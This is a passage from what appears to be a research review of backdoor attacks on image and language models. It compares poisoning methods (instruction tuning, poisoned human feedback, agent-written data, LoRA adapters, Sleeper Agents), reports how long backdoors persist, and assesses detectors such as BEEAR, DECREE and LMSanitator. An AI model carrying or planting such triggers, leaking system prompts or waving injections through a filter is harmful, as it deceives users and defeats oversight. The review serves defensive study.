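In their main experiments, Feng and colleagues tried five datasets, five architectures and three amounts of poison. The average ASR of the unseen variants was at least 90% in all 75 combinations. The researchers tested every victim on the task it had learned together with the backdoor, so these results again show reach across variants, not across tasks. The main results also include no comparison with a clean model, which might respond to the triggers too, because the attacker optimised them to push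 pictures towards the target class.

Lilith's condition suggests that adversarial training might extend the reach of a conspicuous trigger but make a backdoor with a faint trigger harder to plant. A model that has learned to resist small changes should represent similar inputs similarly, so variants of a conspicuous trigger would stay close together and more of them would activate the backdoor. A faint trigger would hardly change the representation. Lilith's experiments do not test these predictions, but earlier work on image models tests them indirectly.

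### Stickers in robust image models

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of image classifiers on poisoned data. They trained one of each pair normally and the other on pictures they had altered slightly, within a fixed limit per pixel, to make it fail. The attacker had put a small sticker on some training pictures of the target class and left their labels correct, which is called a clean-label attack. Such an attack is hard to notice because nothing is mislabelled, and it is usually weak for the same reason.

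| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | ASR, sticker in one corner | ASR, sticker in random corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Ordinary | 99.1% | 17.2% | 4.6% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (common objects) | Ordinary | 90.0% | 64.1% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 99.9% | 95.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Ordinary | 72.4% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
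| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 65.4% | 63.5% |

Adversarial training made the backdoor much stronger on all three datasets. Ordinary errors cannot explain the result on ImageNet. The robust model misclassified almost half of the clean images, but with 1,000 classes, few of those images would have been assigned to the target class by chance.

Weng and colleagues attribute the effect to the features each model uses. An ordinary classifier relies partly on fine details that predict the label well but can be destroyed by a tiny change. Adversarial training makes these details useless, so the model relies on larger, more stable features instead. A sticker is such a feature, and it always appears with the target label. The explanation fits the clean-label setting particularly well, because an ordinary model can label a poisoned picture correctly from its content and relies little on the sticker,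 while a robust model has fewer other features to use.

One of their results fits less well. A trigger that only removes the blue channel from a small area is hard for people to see, and Weng and colleagues class it as a fragile feature, but adversarial training raised its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%.

The last column of the table comes closest to direct evidence that adversarial training widens reach across trigger variants. When the sticker moved from corner to corner, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's ASR fell by half, but the robust model's fell by only five points. However, the sticker was also in random corners in the training pictures. The robust model was therefore better at learning a trigger whose position varied, but the experiment did not test whether it would respond to a position it had never seen. That test would require training with the sticker in one corner and moving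 it afterwards.

In the paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020), the reviewer found the idea of a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness misleading. On this reading, robust models use different features from ordinary models, so they more readily learn triggers that are consistent with the label. This narrower claim is easier to defend because, in attacks that mislabel the poisoned images, ordinary models already learn the trigger almost perfectly, and adversarial training can hardly make them worse.

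Weng and colleagues also found that two defences that look for poisoned pictures by their unusual internal activations did much worse on adversarially trained (robust) models than on ordinary ones. On ImageNet with 1% of the data poisoned, 85% to 100% of the pictures these defences removed from an ordinary model's training data were poisoned, compared with 10% to 13% for a robust model. Trigger inversion followed by retraining did better on robust models. It cut the ASR of a complex trigger on ImageNet from 96.3% to 39.8% in the ordinary model, and from 49.7% to 4.0% in the robust one. But the ordinary models in these comparisons had learned from mislabelled pictures and the robust ones from correctly labelled pictures, so either the labelling or the adversarial training could have caused the results.

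### Which perturbations the training uses

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, call Weng and colleagues' finding incomplete. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with different limits on how far training could alter each pixel. The backdoor grew stronger as the limit rose to 12 on the scale from 0 to 255, which matches what Weng and colleagues found. At a limit of 16, the backdoor almost disappeared, but accuracy on clean images had fallen to about 70%.

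The type of change made more difference than its size. Gao and colleagues also trained models on pictures they had bent by shifting pixels slightly. The next table compares this with changes to pixel colours and with random changes not optimised to fool the model.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Small patch | Adversarial, bending | 84.2% | 3.0% |
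| Small patch | Random bending | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Faint image over the whole picture | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Faint image over the whole picture | Adversarial, pixel by pixel | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Faint image over the whole picture | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

The random changes lowered accuracy about as much as the adversarial ones did, but left around half of the attack's success in place. Searching for harmful changes therefore weakens the attack more than adding ordinary noise does.

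Gao and colleagues suspect that bending distorts a patch, so the model cannot rely on it. Changing each pixel slightly leaves a high-contrast patch recognisable but can easily obscure a faint image. This matches what Lilith's condition suggests about conspicuous and faint triggers. Adversarial training seems to weaken triggers that its perturbations can damage, and it can strengthen those they leave intact, but the largest pixel-by-pixel changes eventually suppressed the patch as well.

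A defender does not know what the trigger looks like, so Gao and colleagues combined both types of training. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. Accuracy fell further on CIFAR-100, from 76.7% to 55.9% in the model with a patch trigger, and one attack with a faint random pattern still succeeded 22.9% of the time. Another defence, which repairs the finished model, kept 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an average ASR of 7.8%, but it needs some data that the defender knows to be clean.

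Later work has not settled on a simple trade-off either. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) sums up five studies with the claim that models robust to "certain types of adversarial attacks" may become more vulnerable to backdoors. The qualification matters because Gao and colleagues' results depend on the type of attack.

Adversarial training can also produce something like a backdoor without an attacker. Some developers save computing power by using a fast version that looks for harmful changes in a single step, but this training sometimes fails abruptly. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 model that classified 76.6% of pictures correctly under the single-step attack used in its training and none under a more thorough attack. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue that the model had learned to recognise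 the perturbations themselves, which contain a pattern typical of each class and so act like weak triggers. Unlike an attacker's trigger, these patterns lead to the correct class.

Zhao and colleagues do not examine other tasks or other variants of a planted trigger. But their interpretation implies that the baseline for a robust model with a backdoor should be a clean model with the same adversarial training, not one with ordinary training.

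### Why more variants need not mean more tasks

The image studies do not show how adversarial training affects a trigger's reach across tasks, because each model was trained on poisoned data for one task and tested only on that task. To test this directly, an experimenter could plant the same backdoor in an ordinary pre-trained model and an adversarially trained one, fine-tune both for the same set of tasks, and compare their ASR and label coverage with those of clean models of each kind.

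There are reasons to expect the robust model's backdoor to transfer better to new tasks. Gao and colleagues note that adversarial training can help when adapting a model to a new task, which suggests that some of the model's features remain useful there. Jin and colleagues found signs that a backdoor lasts longer when it uses features that the user's training preserves. A trigger tied to stable features might therefore survive fine-tuning more often.

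Even if the backdoor survived, that would not determine which label a trigger produces. A robust model might preserve POR's vectors and still map every trigger to the same label, in which case the ASR would rise but label coverage would not change.

For some attacks, adversarial training could reduce the trigger's reach across tasks. TransTroj's trigger changes each colour value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Weng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models to resist changes of up to 8, and Gao and colleagues tried limits between 4 and 16. Fine-tuning with perturbations of this size would teach the model to ignore changes much like the trigger. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a faint trigger covering the whole picture nearly stopped working under such training, and TransTroj's might too. But Gao and colleagues applied their defence while the model was learning the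 backdoor, whereas someone fine-tuning a TransTroj model would start with the backdoor already in place.

### Perturbations inside a language model

A defender can also apply adversarial training after the attacker has planted the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested this on language models. The model kept the backdoor behaviour and came to respond more precisely to the true trigger. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun et al., 2024) cites this result as evidence that such training can reinforce a backdoor.

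Adversarial training can narrow a backdoor's reach if the defender's search finds only imitations of the trigger. Training then penalises the bad behaviour after the imitations but leaves its link to the real trigger untouched, so the model learns to tell them apart. Fewer variants set off the backdoor, which also makes it harder to find, since a tester who comes close to the trigger no longer sees anything wrong. In Weng and colleagues' robust image models, by contrast, the backdoor tolerated changes in the trigger sticker's position better. This is probably because the models trained on slightly altered poisoned pictures that kept their labels, so nothing taught them to reject inexact versions of the trigger.

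Zeng and colleagues compared the internal representations of prompts with and without the trigger in several backdoored language models, instead of searching for trigger words. In each model, the trigger moved the representations in roughly the same direction, whatever the prompt. NeuBA and POR create such a shift on purpose, but the attacks in these models were designed only to produce a certain behaviour.

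Their method, BEEAR, looks for that shift directly. Let F(x, δ) be the model's output for a prompt x when the defender adds a vector δ to the representations in one of the middle layers. For each prompt, the defender supplies a safe answer yₛ and an unwanted answer yₕ. The first step is to find the δ that minimises

Σ [ L(F(x, δ), yₕ) − L(F(x, δ), yₛ) ],

where L is the penalty for an output that differs from the given answer. The result is a single disturbance that pushes the model towards the unwanted answers on all the prompts. In the second step, the defender keeps δ fixed and trains the weights to minimise

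Σ L(F(x, δ), yₛ) + Σ L(F(xₚ), yₚ),

where the pairs (xₚ, yₚ) are ordinary prompts with good answers, which keep the model useful. The defender then repeats both steps. This is adversarial training, but the model learns to withstand a disturbance inside the network, so the defender does not need to know what the trigger is or where in the prompt it appears.

Zeng and colleagues found that BEEAR cut the success rate of backdoors planted through human-preference training from over 95% to less than 1%. They also built their own version of a *Sleeper Agents* model, which writes safe code when the prompt mentions one year and insecure code when it mentions another. BEEAR cut that backdoor's success rate from 47% to 0%, but this does not show that it would have worked on the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained.

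*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports similar success with internal disturbances on five backdoored language models. The researchers assumed the defender did not know the triggers and trained without any triggered prompts. They found no substantial evidence that the training harmed performance on prompts without a trigger. The two results are not fully independent, because both teams used models that Rando and his colleagues had backdoored through human-preference training.

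Lilith's account of trigger variants suggests why this approach might also work against a backdoor with many triggers. If all the successful variants produce similar representations, one internal disturbance can represent them all, and the defender need not find each one. In Lilith's tests, defences that reshaped the model's representations suppressed the unseen variants more than defences that cleaned the input did, though they often lowered accuracy more. Defending against a backdoor like UOR's, which deliberately spreads its triggers apart, would probably require a separate disturbance for each trigger.

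Both language-model defences require the defender to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like. Zeng and colleagues paired harmful requests with refusals and with the opening of a compliant answer, and the other team used a separate collection of harmful text. Such data is easy to supply for a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests. But a pre-trained model might become a spam filter or a news classifier, and the defender cannot specify an unwanted answer until somebody has chosen the task.

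## Backdoors in general-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model doesn't need a new final layer for each task, because it reads an instruction and an input and writes its answer as text. An attacker can therefore target a specific behaviour, such as refusing to answer, recommending a certain brand or giving one fixed reply. This largely removes the problem of label coverage. Being able to name the bad behaviour also helps defenders.

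The backdoor still has to work with instructions that were not part of its training and survive later training. Many people use a general-purpose model without training it further, so the attacker's changes reach them intact. But if the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, the backdoor must first survive the developer's own instruction and safety training. Some attackers in these experiments also control less than those who plant NeuBA or POR, since they contribute only part of the training data and do not edit the weights directly.

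### A phrase that misleads the model on unseen tasks

Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks, each introduced by a written instruction, so that the model learns to follow instructions for unseen tasks. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan et al., 2023) tested whether a backdoor would also spread to unseen tasks.

In their first experiment, the researchers tried to make a model judge any text favourably if it contained a trigger, the name of a film character. They trained versions of the language model T5 on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, half about sentiment and half about toxic language, and added poisoned examples to five of the ten. They then put the name into negative texts from 13 other datasets and counted how often the model called these texts positive, or harmless if the task was to spot abuse. With 100 mislabelled examples, about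 2% of the training data, a model with 3 billion parameters made this error 92.8% of the time.

All the test texts were negative, so a backdoor that reversed the model's answers would have scored just as well. A variant of the attack gives better evidence of control. Its poisoned examples were correctly labelled positive texts, so the model had no wrong answers to imitate. With 100 of these examples, the trigger still made the model misjudge 55.6% of the negative texts, and with 400 it made the model misjudge 77.6%.

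The second experiment aimed to make the model fail at any task. Wan and colleagues trained models on 756 tasks and tested them on 119 others, from categories absent from training. The poisoned examples trained the model to answer with the trigger phrase. The trigger lowered the poisoned model's scores by 39.3 points on average, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model. But the poisoned model mostly did not repeat the phrase. Its answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for the unpoisoned model. The failure spread to unseen tasks much better than the attacker's chosen answer did. The same difference separates BadPre and FAB from attacks that aim to produce a particular label.

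The spread of the failure depended on how many tasks contained poisoned examples. When the researchers put all 756 poisoned examples into two tasks, the trigger lowered scores by only 10.6 points. With 18 tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs, and with 36 it ranged from 42.9 to 46.0. A model that sees the trigger in only two tasks can presumably learn a rule that applies only to them. Zhang, Shen and colleagues did the opposite in *The Ripple Effect*, confining a backdoor to one task by training the model on several others.

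Both experiments measured how well the backdoors worked across tasks, but neither trained the finished models further to test whether the backdoors would survive. The results suggest that models take longer to learn the poison than the ordinary tasks. Stopping training early cut the first backdoor's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4% and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

### A trigger that unlocks harmful answers

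Developers often use human feedback to make chatbots safer. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who is one of the people comparing answers, and who adds a trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better.

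Let r(p, x) be the reward for answer x to prompt p, and let t be the trigger. The attacker wants a reward model with

r(p, safe) > r(p, harmful) and r(p ⊕ t, harmful) > r(p ⊕ t, safe).

The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters preferred the answer that people had judged safer.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
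| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 comparisons) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A model that is right 74% of the time would score 26% if the trigger reversed all its judgements, so at 5% poisoning the trigger reversed nearly all of them.

Rando and Tramèr found that getting the backdoor into the chatbot itself was harder. In LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, it required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. One obstacle is that the attacker cannot choose or mislabel the answers the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning. When the attack succeeded, the trigger also unlocked harmful answers to requests and topics absent from training. A backdoor for a single topic needed only 3% but had little effect on other topics. These tests covered one kind of behaviour in a finished chatbot.

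They attributed the backdoor's generality to reinforcement learning, because the same poisoned data did not produce a general backdoor under ordinary supervised training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) later cast doubt on this explanation in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They used supervised training to plant a similar backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it worked on test questions outside the training data. Those questions may have resembled the training questions more closely than in the earlier study, but reinforcement learning is evidently not always necessary.

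The two studies also disagree about whether to measure the attacker's effort by the share of training data that is poisoned or by the number of poisoned examples the model sees. Rando and Tramèr found that two passes over data with 3% poison worked less well than one pass with 5%, and inferred that the share matters more. Souly and colleagues concluded that the number matters more. Repeating an example differs from adding a new one, though, and reinforcement learning may behave differently from the kinds of training that Souly and colleagues studied.

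### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the pre-training data, which would make large models harder to attack because developers train them on more text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or twice that amount. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger.

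The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack needed the same percentage at both sizes, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the larger amount of clean text.

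They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct needed. The result was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

The researchers poisoned each model separately, so these experiments measure how well the attacker's method works across model sizes and amounts of data. They do not show that 250 documents would be enough to implant every kind of behaviour. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to implant, and in the experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, backdoors that produced it survived later training far better than those that made the model comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic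 safety training.

### Poisoned data written by an agent

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language-model agent to choose triggers and write poisoned examples, then fine-tuned other models on those examples. One backdoor made a model recommend a specific restaurant chain, and another made it claim that the chain was a famous AI company. The table gives the ASR for different numbers of poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 clean ones.

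| Model | Recommendation, 100 examples | Recommendation, 200 examples | False claim, 100 examples | False claim, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 96.3% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.8% | 94.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.5% | 94.7% | 43.7% | 63.1% |

Li and colleagues say AutoBackdoor achieves an attack success rate above 90% with 200 examples. All the results here meet that figure except Qwen's on the false-claim task. They also write that AutoBackdoor outperformed two older attacks on that task with 100 examples, but they report higher rates for the older attacks, 46.9% and 48.7%. With 200 examples, AutoBackdoor scored about 98% on medical misinformation, financial fraud and political bias.

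The recommendation task needs a clean model as a baseline, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The trigger is an ordinary phrase for a type of food that the target chain is famous for, so a clean model might often recommend the chain anyway. With only ten poisoned examples, AutoBackdoor and four older attacks scored between 30% and 61%, and some of that may be the models' normal behaviour.

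The attack was much weaker at manipulating reviews of scientific papers. Li and colleagues tried to make a 14-billion-parameter model recommend acceptance whenever a paper contained the trigger. Even when they poisoned half the data, the ASR reached only 56%, and only if the model had first learned to write normal reviews. They suspect that a short trigger has less influence in a long paper. POR had a similar problem with emails, where its triggers had to be inserted several times.

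Li and colleagues describe their method as general because it worked on many tasks, but they prepared new data and trained a new model for each one. The results therefore show that an attacker can reuse the method, as with Eminence's image pattern, but not that a single trigger works in many tasks. Wan and colleagues tested whether one could.

### Which part of the trigger the model learns

LoRA trains a small set of weights, called an adapter, that people often publish separately from the model it modifies. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in an adapter that turns Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an AI system's instructions. The trigger, a citation of a section in an internet standard (an "RFC"), made the filter label prompt injections harmless. With 25 poisoned training examples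 among about 570, the trigger worked every time, and accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed at about 96%.

Lelle then tried 42 prefixes to find out what the model had learned to recognise. The table shows how often different kinds of prefix got an injection past the filter. An adapter trained without poisoned data let no injections through with any of the prefixes.

| Prefix | 20 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
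|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 53% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations, with a section number | 26% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 20% | 90% |
| Citations of other standards, with a section number | 4% | 17% |
| Citations of other standards, without a section number | 3% | 18% |
| Section number alone | 0% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 1% | 3% |

The model evidently learned to recognise "RFC" and largely ignored the structure of the citation. Lelle calls this token-level generalisation. That label is slightly too narrow, because the trigger still worked after changes in capitalisation and spacing, which can change the tokens. The variants also worked better as the amount of poison rose. With 20 poisoned examples, other RFC citations succeeded half as often as the exact trigger, and with 50, almost as often.

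This pattern did not hold for every model and trigger. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same trigger, responded to the trigger's first word, a common preposition. Injections succeeded 90% of the time with prefixes that began with this word, compared with only 5% for other prefixes. Such a backdoor could easily activate by accident. When Lelle trained Qwen on a longer trigger made of common words, the model learned a combination of words and did not respond to any of the other kinds of prefix.

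These results all concern whether a backdoor responds to variants of its trigger within one two-label task. Some backdoors respond to few variants. When Souly and colleagues tested their models with phrases that looked similar to the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally. An attacker therefore cannot rely on a variant to work, and a model may still have a backdoor even if it doesn't respond to the few plausible phrases a tester tries.

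### Survival through a user's own fine-tuning

Further training on clean data weakens many of these backdoors. A backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German slowly faded when Souly and colleagues continued pre-training on clean text. In the AutoBackdoor experiments, fine-tuning on clean data lowered the attack success rate on Llama from 96.3% to 73.5% for recommendations and from 98.3% to 68.8% for false claims. Four older attacks ended between 70% and 79%. Li and colleagues claim that agent-written backdoors are harder to remove, but these results do not support that claim for ordinary fine-tuning.

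Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test, in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They planted backdoors that made small language models refuse to answer when a film-review prompt contained a trigger. They then fine-tuned the models as a user might, first on clean film reviews and then on programming and mathematics. Every ASR in the table is for film-review prompts.

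| Attack | Qwen 1.5B, at release | Qwen, after reviews | Qwen, after code and maths | Llama 1B, at release | Llama, after reviews | Llama, after code and maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets with rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger optimised for initial success | 100% | 4% | 17% | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| BadEdit, which edits the weights directly | 53% | 54% | 52% | 49% | 53% | 55% |
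| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A backdoor with a perfect ASR at release can still fade, as the optimised trigger in the second row shows. BadEdit hardly faded, but it worked only about half the time to begin with. Cui and colleagues designed P-Trojan, which optimises the trigger for durability. Much like RIPPLe, it aims to make the user's training strengthen the backdoor, or at least not work against it.

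P-Trojan's perfect scores came from tests in which the researchers mixed clean film reviews into the training on code and mathematics, as a user might do to stop the model from forgetting its earlier task. Without these reviews, the ASR on Qwen 1.5B fell to 67%, and accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%. Cui and colleagues' mathematical argument has the same limit. It assumes that the user's training does not make the model worse at the task the attacker used, so the backdoor is less protected if the attacker guesses wrongly which task the user will preserve.

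Cui and colleagues measured P-Trojan's durability but did not test whether the trigger also made the models refuse programming or mathematics questions. P-Trojan is therefore a durable task-specific backdoor, and their results do not show that it would work on a user's new task.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) comes closer to testing both. Its backdoor makes a model reveal its hidden system prompt when the input reaches a certain length. The backdoor was planted using programming data, and the model was then fine-tuned to classify news. It still worked in the news task, but its attack success rate fell to about 40%. Clean accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean one, so a normal accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor. This is evidence that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning and work in an unrelated task, although only one such task was tested.

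*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies whether backdoors persist in agents that write software over many steps. The attacker wants the agent to make a harmful tool call, and the backdoor has to survive clean fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning that rewards completed tasks. In *Sleeper Agents*, by contrast, the later training was meant to make the model safe.

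### What carries over from BERT

Most of the evidence on task-agnostic backdoors comes from much smaller models that only assign labels. The usual version of BERT has about 110 million parameters. Cheng, Du and colleagues tested SynGhost on models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters and did not test it on text generation. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues find that most attacks and defences for language models concern text classification, and suggest that a model may learn the link between trigger and output more easily in classification.

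One way to judge whether the older results carry over is to look at how model size affects backdoors in the newer experiments.

| Experiment | Sizes compared (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, favourable judgements | 770 million and 3 billion | The larger model's error rate was more than twice as high |
| Wan and colleagues, failure on any task | 770 million and 11 billion | Scores fell by 36.9 points in the smaller model and 25.0 in the larger |
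| Rando and Tramèr, harmful answers | 7 and 13 billion | Both needed about 5% poisoned comparisons |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents were enough at every size |
| Lelle, injection filter with five poisoned examples | 1.5 and 7 billion | ASR of 0% in the smaller model and 58% in the larger |
| Cui and colleagues, refusal with a rare-token trigger | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | ASR at release of 100% in the smaller model and 46% in the larger |

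Larger models were easier to attack in some experiments and harder in others, even within the work of Wan and colleagues. Parameter count alone is therefore not enough to reliably predict, from results on BERT, how a backdoor will behave in a large model. The planted behaviour and the training method seem to matter at least as much as size.

Some findings appear to hold for both kinds of model. Simple rare-word triggers often fade when the user retrains the whole model, as BadNets triggers did in BERT and again in Cui and colleagues' tests. Attackers can more easily make a model fail across many tasks than make it produce a chosen output across them. The triggers in the language models used to test BEEAR also shifted representations much as NeuBA's and POR's do.

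POR's and UOR's methods are less certain to work in a model that writes text. Both attacks rely on a new final layer turning one vector into one label. A language model produces an answer token by token, and each token depends on the ones before it, so fixing a single vector might influence the first word but would not determine a whole paragraph. An attacker who can train the model on complete answers also has less need for such vectors.

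The older attacks remain relevant when a user turns a large model into a classifier by adding a final layer, because the attacker again cannot know the labels. *The Ripple Effect* reports uneven side effects in OPT-1.3B, but this is limited evidence of what could happen, since that model is far smaller than the largest ones in the table and the researchers trained only the new layer. Testing whether the BERT results carry over would require planting the same task-agnostic backdoor in models of several sizes and fine-tuning all their weights for many tasks.

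## Detecting and removing a backdoor before the task is known

BEEAR needs an example of the unwanted answer, which a defender cannot supply before the task is known. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) argues that the best detectors for text classifiers fail on task-agnostic backdoors for a related reason, because they search for a trigger that produces a particular label. Task-agnostic backdoors do seem harder to find with detectors of that kind. The claim that they are harder to find is much weaker for detectors that search for the single vector, shared by all inputs with the same trigger, that attacks such as POR plant in the model.

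### How trigger inversion works

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger from the model itself. Suppose a defender has a finished image classifier g(f(x)) and some clean pictures. To test a label c, the defender looks for a pattern t and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel. The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t,

and the defender searches for the m and t that minimise

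Σ L(g(f(x′)), c) + λ‖m‖₁.

The first part is small when all the altered pictures get label c. The second part is the sum of the mask's entries, so it is small when the pattern replaces little of the picture.

The defender repeats the search for every label and compares the masks. Getting a clean classifier to label every picture "truck" takes a large change. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so one label needs a much smaller mask than the rest. For example, the tenth label would be suspicious if the defender had to replace a quarter of the picture for each of the other nine but only 2% for the tenth. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target, because the search covers every label.

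A pre-trained model has no final layer g and no labels c, so the first part of the objective is undefined. The defender could train a classifier on top of the model and scan that instead. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, using an image encoder with a backdoor that made it represent pictures containing the trigger like the digit one in photographs of house numbers. They trained three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse and ABS, two scanners designed for classifiers.

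| Classifier's task | Contains the attacker's target | Neural Cleanse (suspicious above 2) | ABS (suspicious above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Common objects | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| German traffic signs | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners found the backdoor only when the classifier's task contained the attacker's target. A defender who doesn't know the target would have to guess a suitable task and obtain data for it. The experiment covered only one encoder, and Feng and colleagues gave no ASR for the other two classifiers, so it is unclear whether the scanners missed a working backdoor in them or had little to find. Either way, the encoder would still put at risk anyone who later trained it on house numbers.

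Searching for a trigger is harder in text because a gradient cannot move smoothly from one word to the next. PICCOLO, a scanner for text classifiers, instead adjusts the probability that each word is part of the trigger. Wei and colleagues planted POR in 12 language models, trained a four-topic news classifier on each, and ran PICCOLO 20 times per classifier. Only 8 of the 240 searches settled on a candidate, and none of the candidates was a real trigger. Wei and colleagues had removed a PICCOLO step that assumes the backdoor is in the final layer, but that step only filters candidates, so keeping it could not have helped these searches find a real trigger.

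They also plotted the search objective around the correct trigger and found that the region from which a search could reach the trigger was much smaller with POR than with BadNets. This is fairly direct evidence that ordinary inversion works less well on task-agnostic backdoors than on task-specific ones, though it comes from only one attack of each kind.

### DECREE and the patch that makes pictures alike

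DECREE, the detector that Feng and colleagues designed, replaces the label with a condition on the representations. The defender looks for the smallest mask that gives

average of s(f(x′ᵢ), f(x′ⱼ)) > 0.99,

where s is the cosine similarity and the average runs over pairs of altered pictures. If a small patch is enough to give very different pictures nearly the same representation, the encoder probably has a backdoor.

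Measurements on 1,024 pictures show why this works. Adding the trigger raised the average similarity from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

DECREE detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. The three it missed all came from an attack that ties the trigger to several captions instead of one picture, so triggered pictures cluster less tightly. The defender needs the encoder's weights and about 1,000 unlabelled pictures, which can come from a dataset the encoder wasn't trained on. In a timing test on small encoders, a DECREE scan took 15 to 20 seconds, while Neural Cleanse and ABS took about 3 to 10 minutes after more than an hour spent training a classifier.

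These rates apply to strong backdoors triggered by small patches. For attacks whose target is a picture, Feng and colleagues tested only encoders with an ASR of at least 99%. DECREE missed another attack that spreads its trigger over the whole picture, because no small mask can reproduce it.

Feng and colleagues had some reason to set image-wide triggers aside in 2023. They had adapted two to BadEncoder, and both reached an ASR of about 10%, no better than chance. TransTroj has since shown that such a trigger can work very well in an encoder, and DECREE would probably miss it.

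### LMSanitator and the attacker's vector

Wei and colleagues built LMSanitator for text models and gave up on recovering the trigger word. They insert a few trainable vectors p among the word embeddings of clean sentences, and adjust p to minimise

−D + V.

D is the average squared distance between f(x ⊕ p) and f(x), so the search favours insertions that change the model's output a lot. V measures how much f(x ⊕ p) varies from sentence to sentence, so the search also favours insertions that produce similar outputs for all sentences. Another penalty steers later searches away from vectors already found.

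The search can move in small steps because p does not have to match any real word. A successful search finds the attacker's vector, even if the trigger remains unknown. The defender discards results where p lies outside the range of real word embeddings or where the outputs still vary too much. If any vector remains after 30 searches, LMSanitator classifies the model as backdoored.

Wei and colleagues tested 480 backdoored and 480 clean models. A classifier might use the vector of the classification token, of a hidden word or of every word, so the defender has to search each kind of output separately. BToP, one of the attacks in the table, targets the hidden word.

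| Output searched | Backdoored models missed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classification token | POR: 2 of 120; NeuBA: 18 of 120 | 24 of 240 |
| Hidden word | BToP: 1 of 120 | 4 of 120 |
| All words | POR for named entities: 19 of 120 | 1 of 120 |

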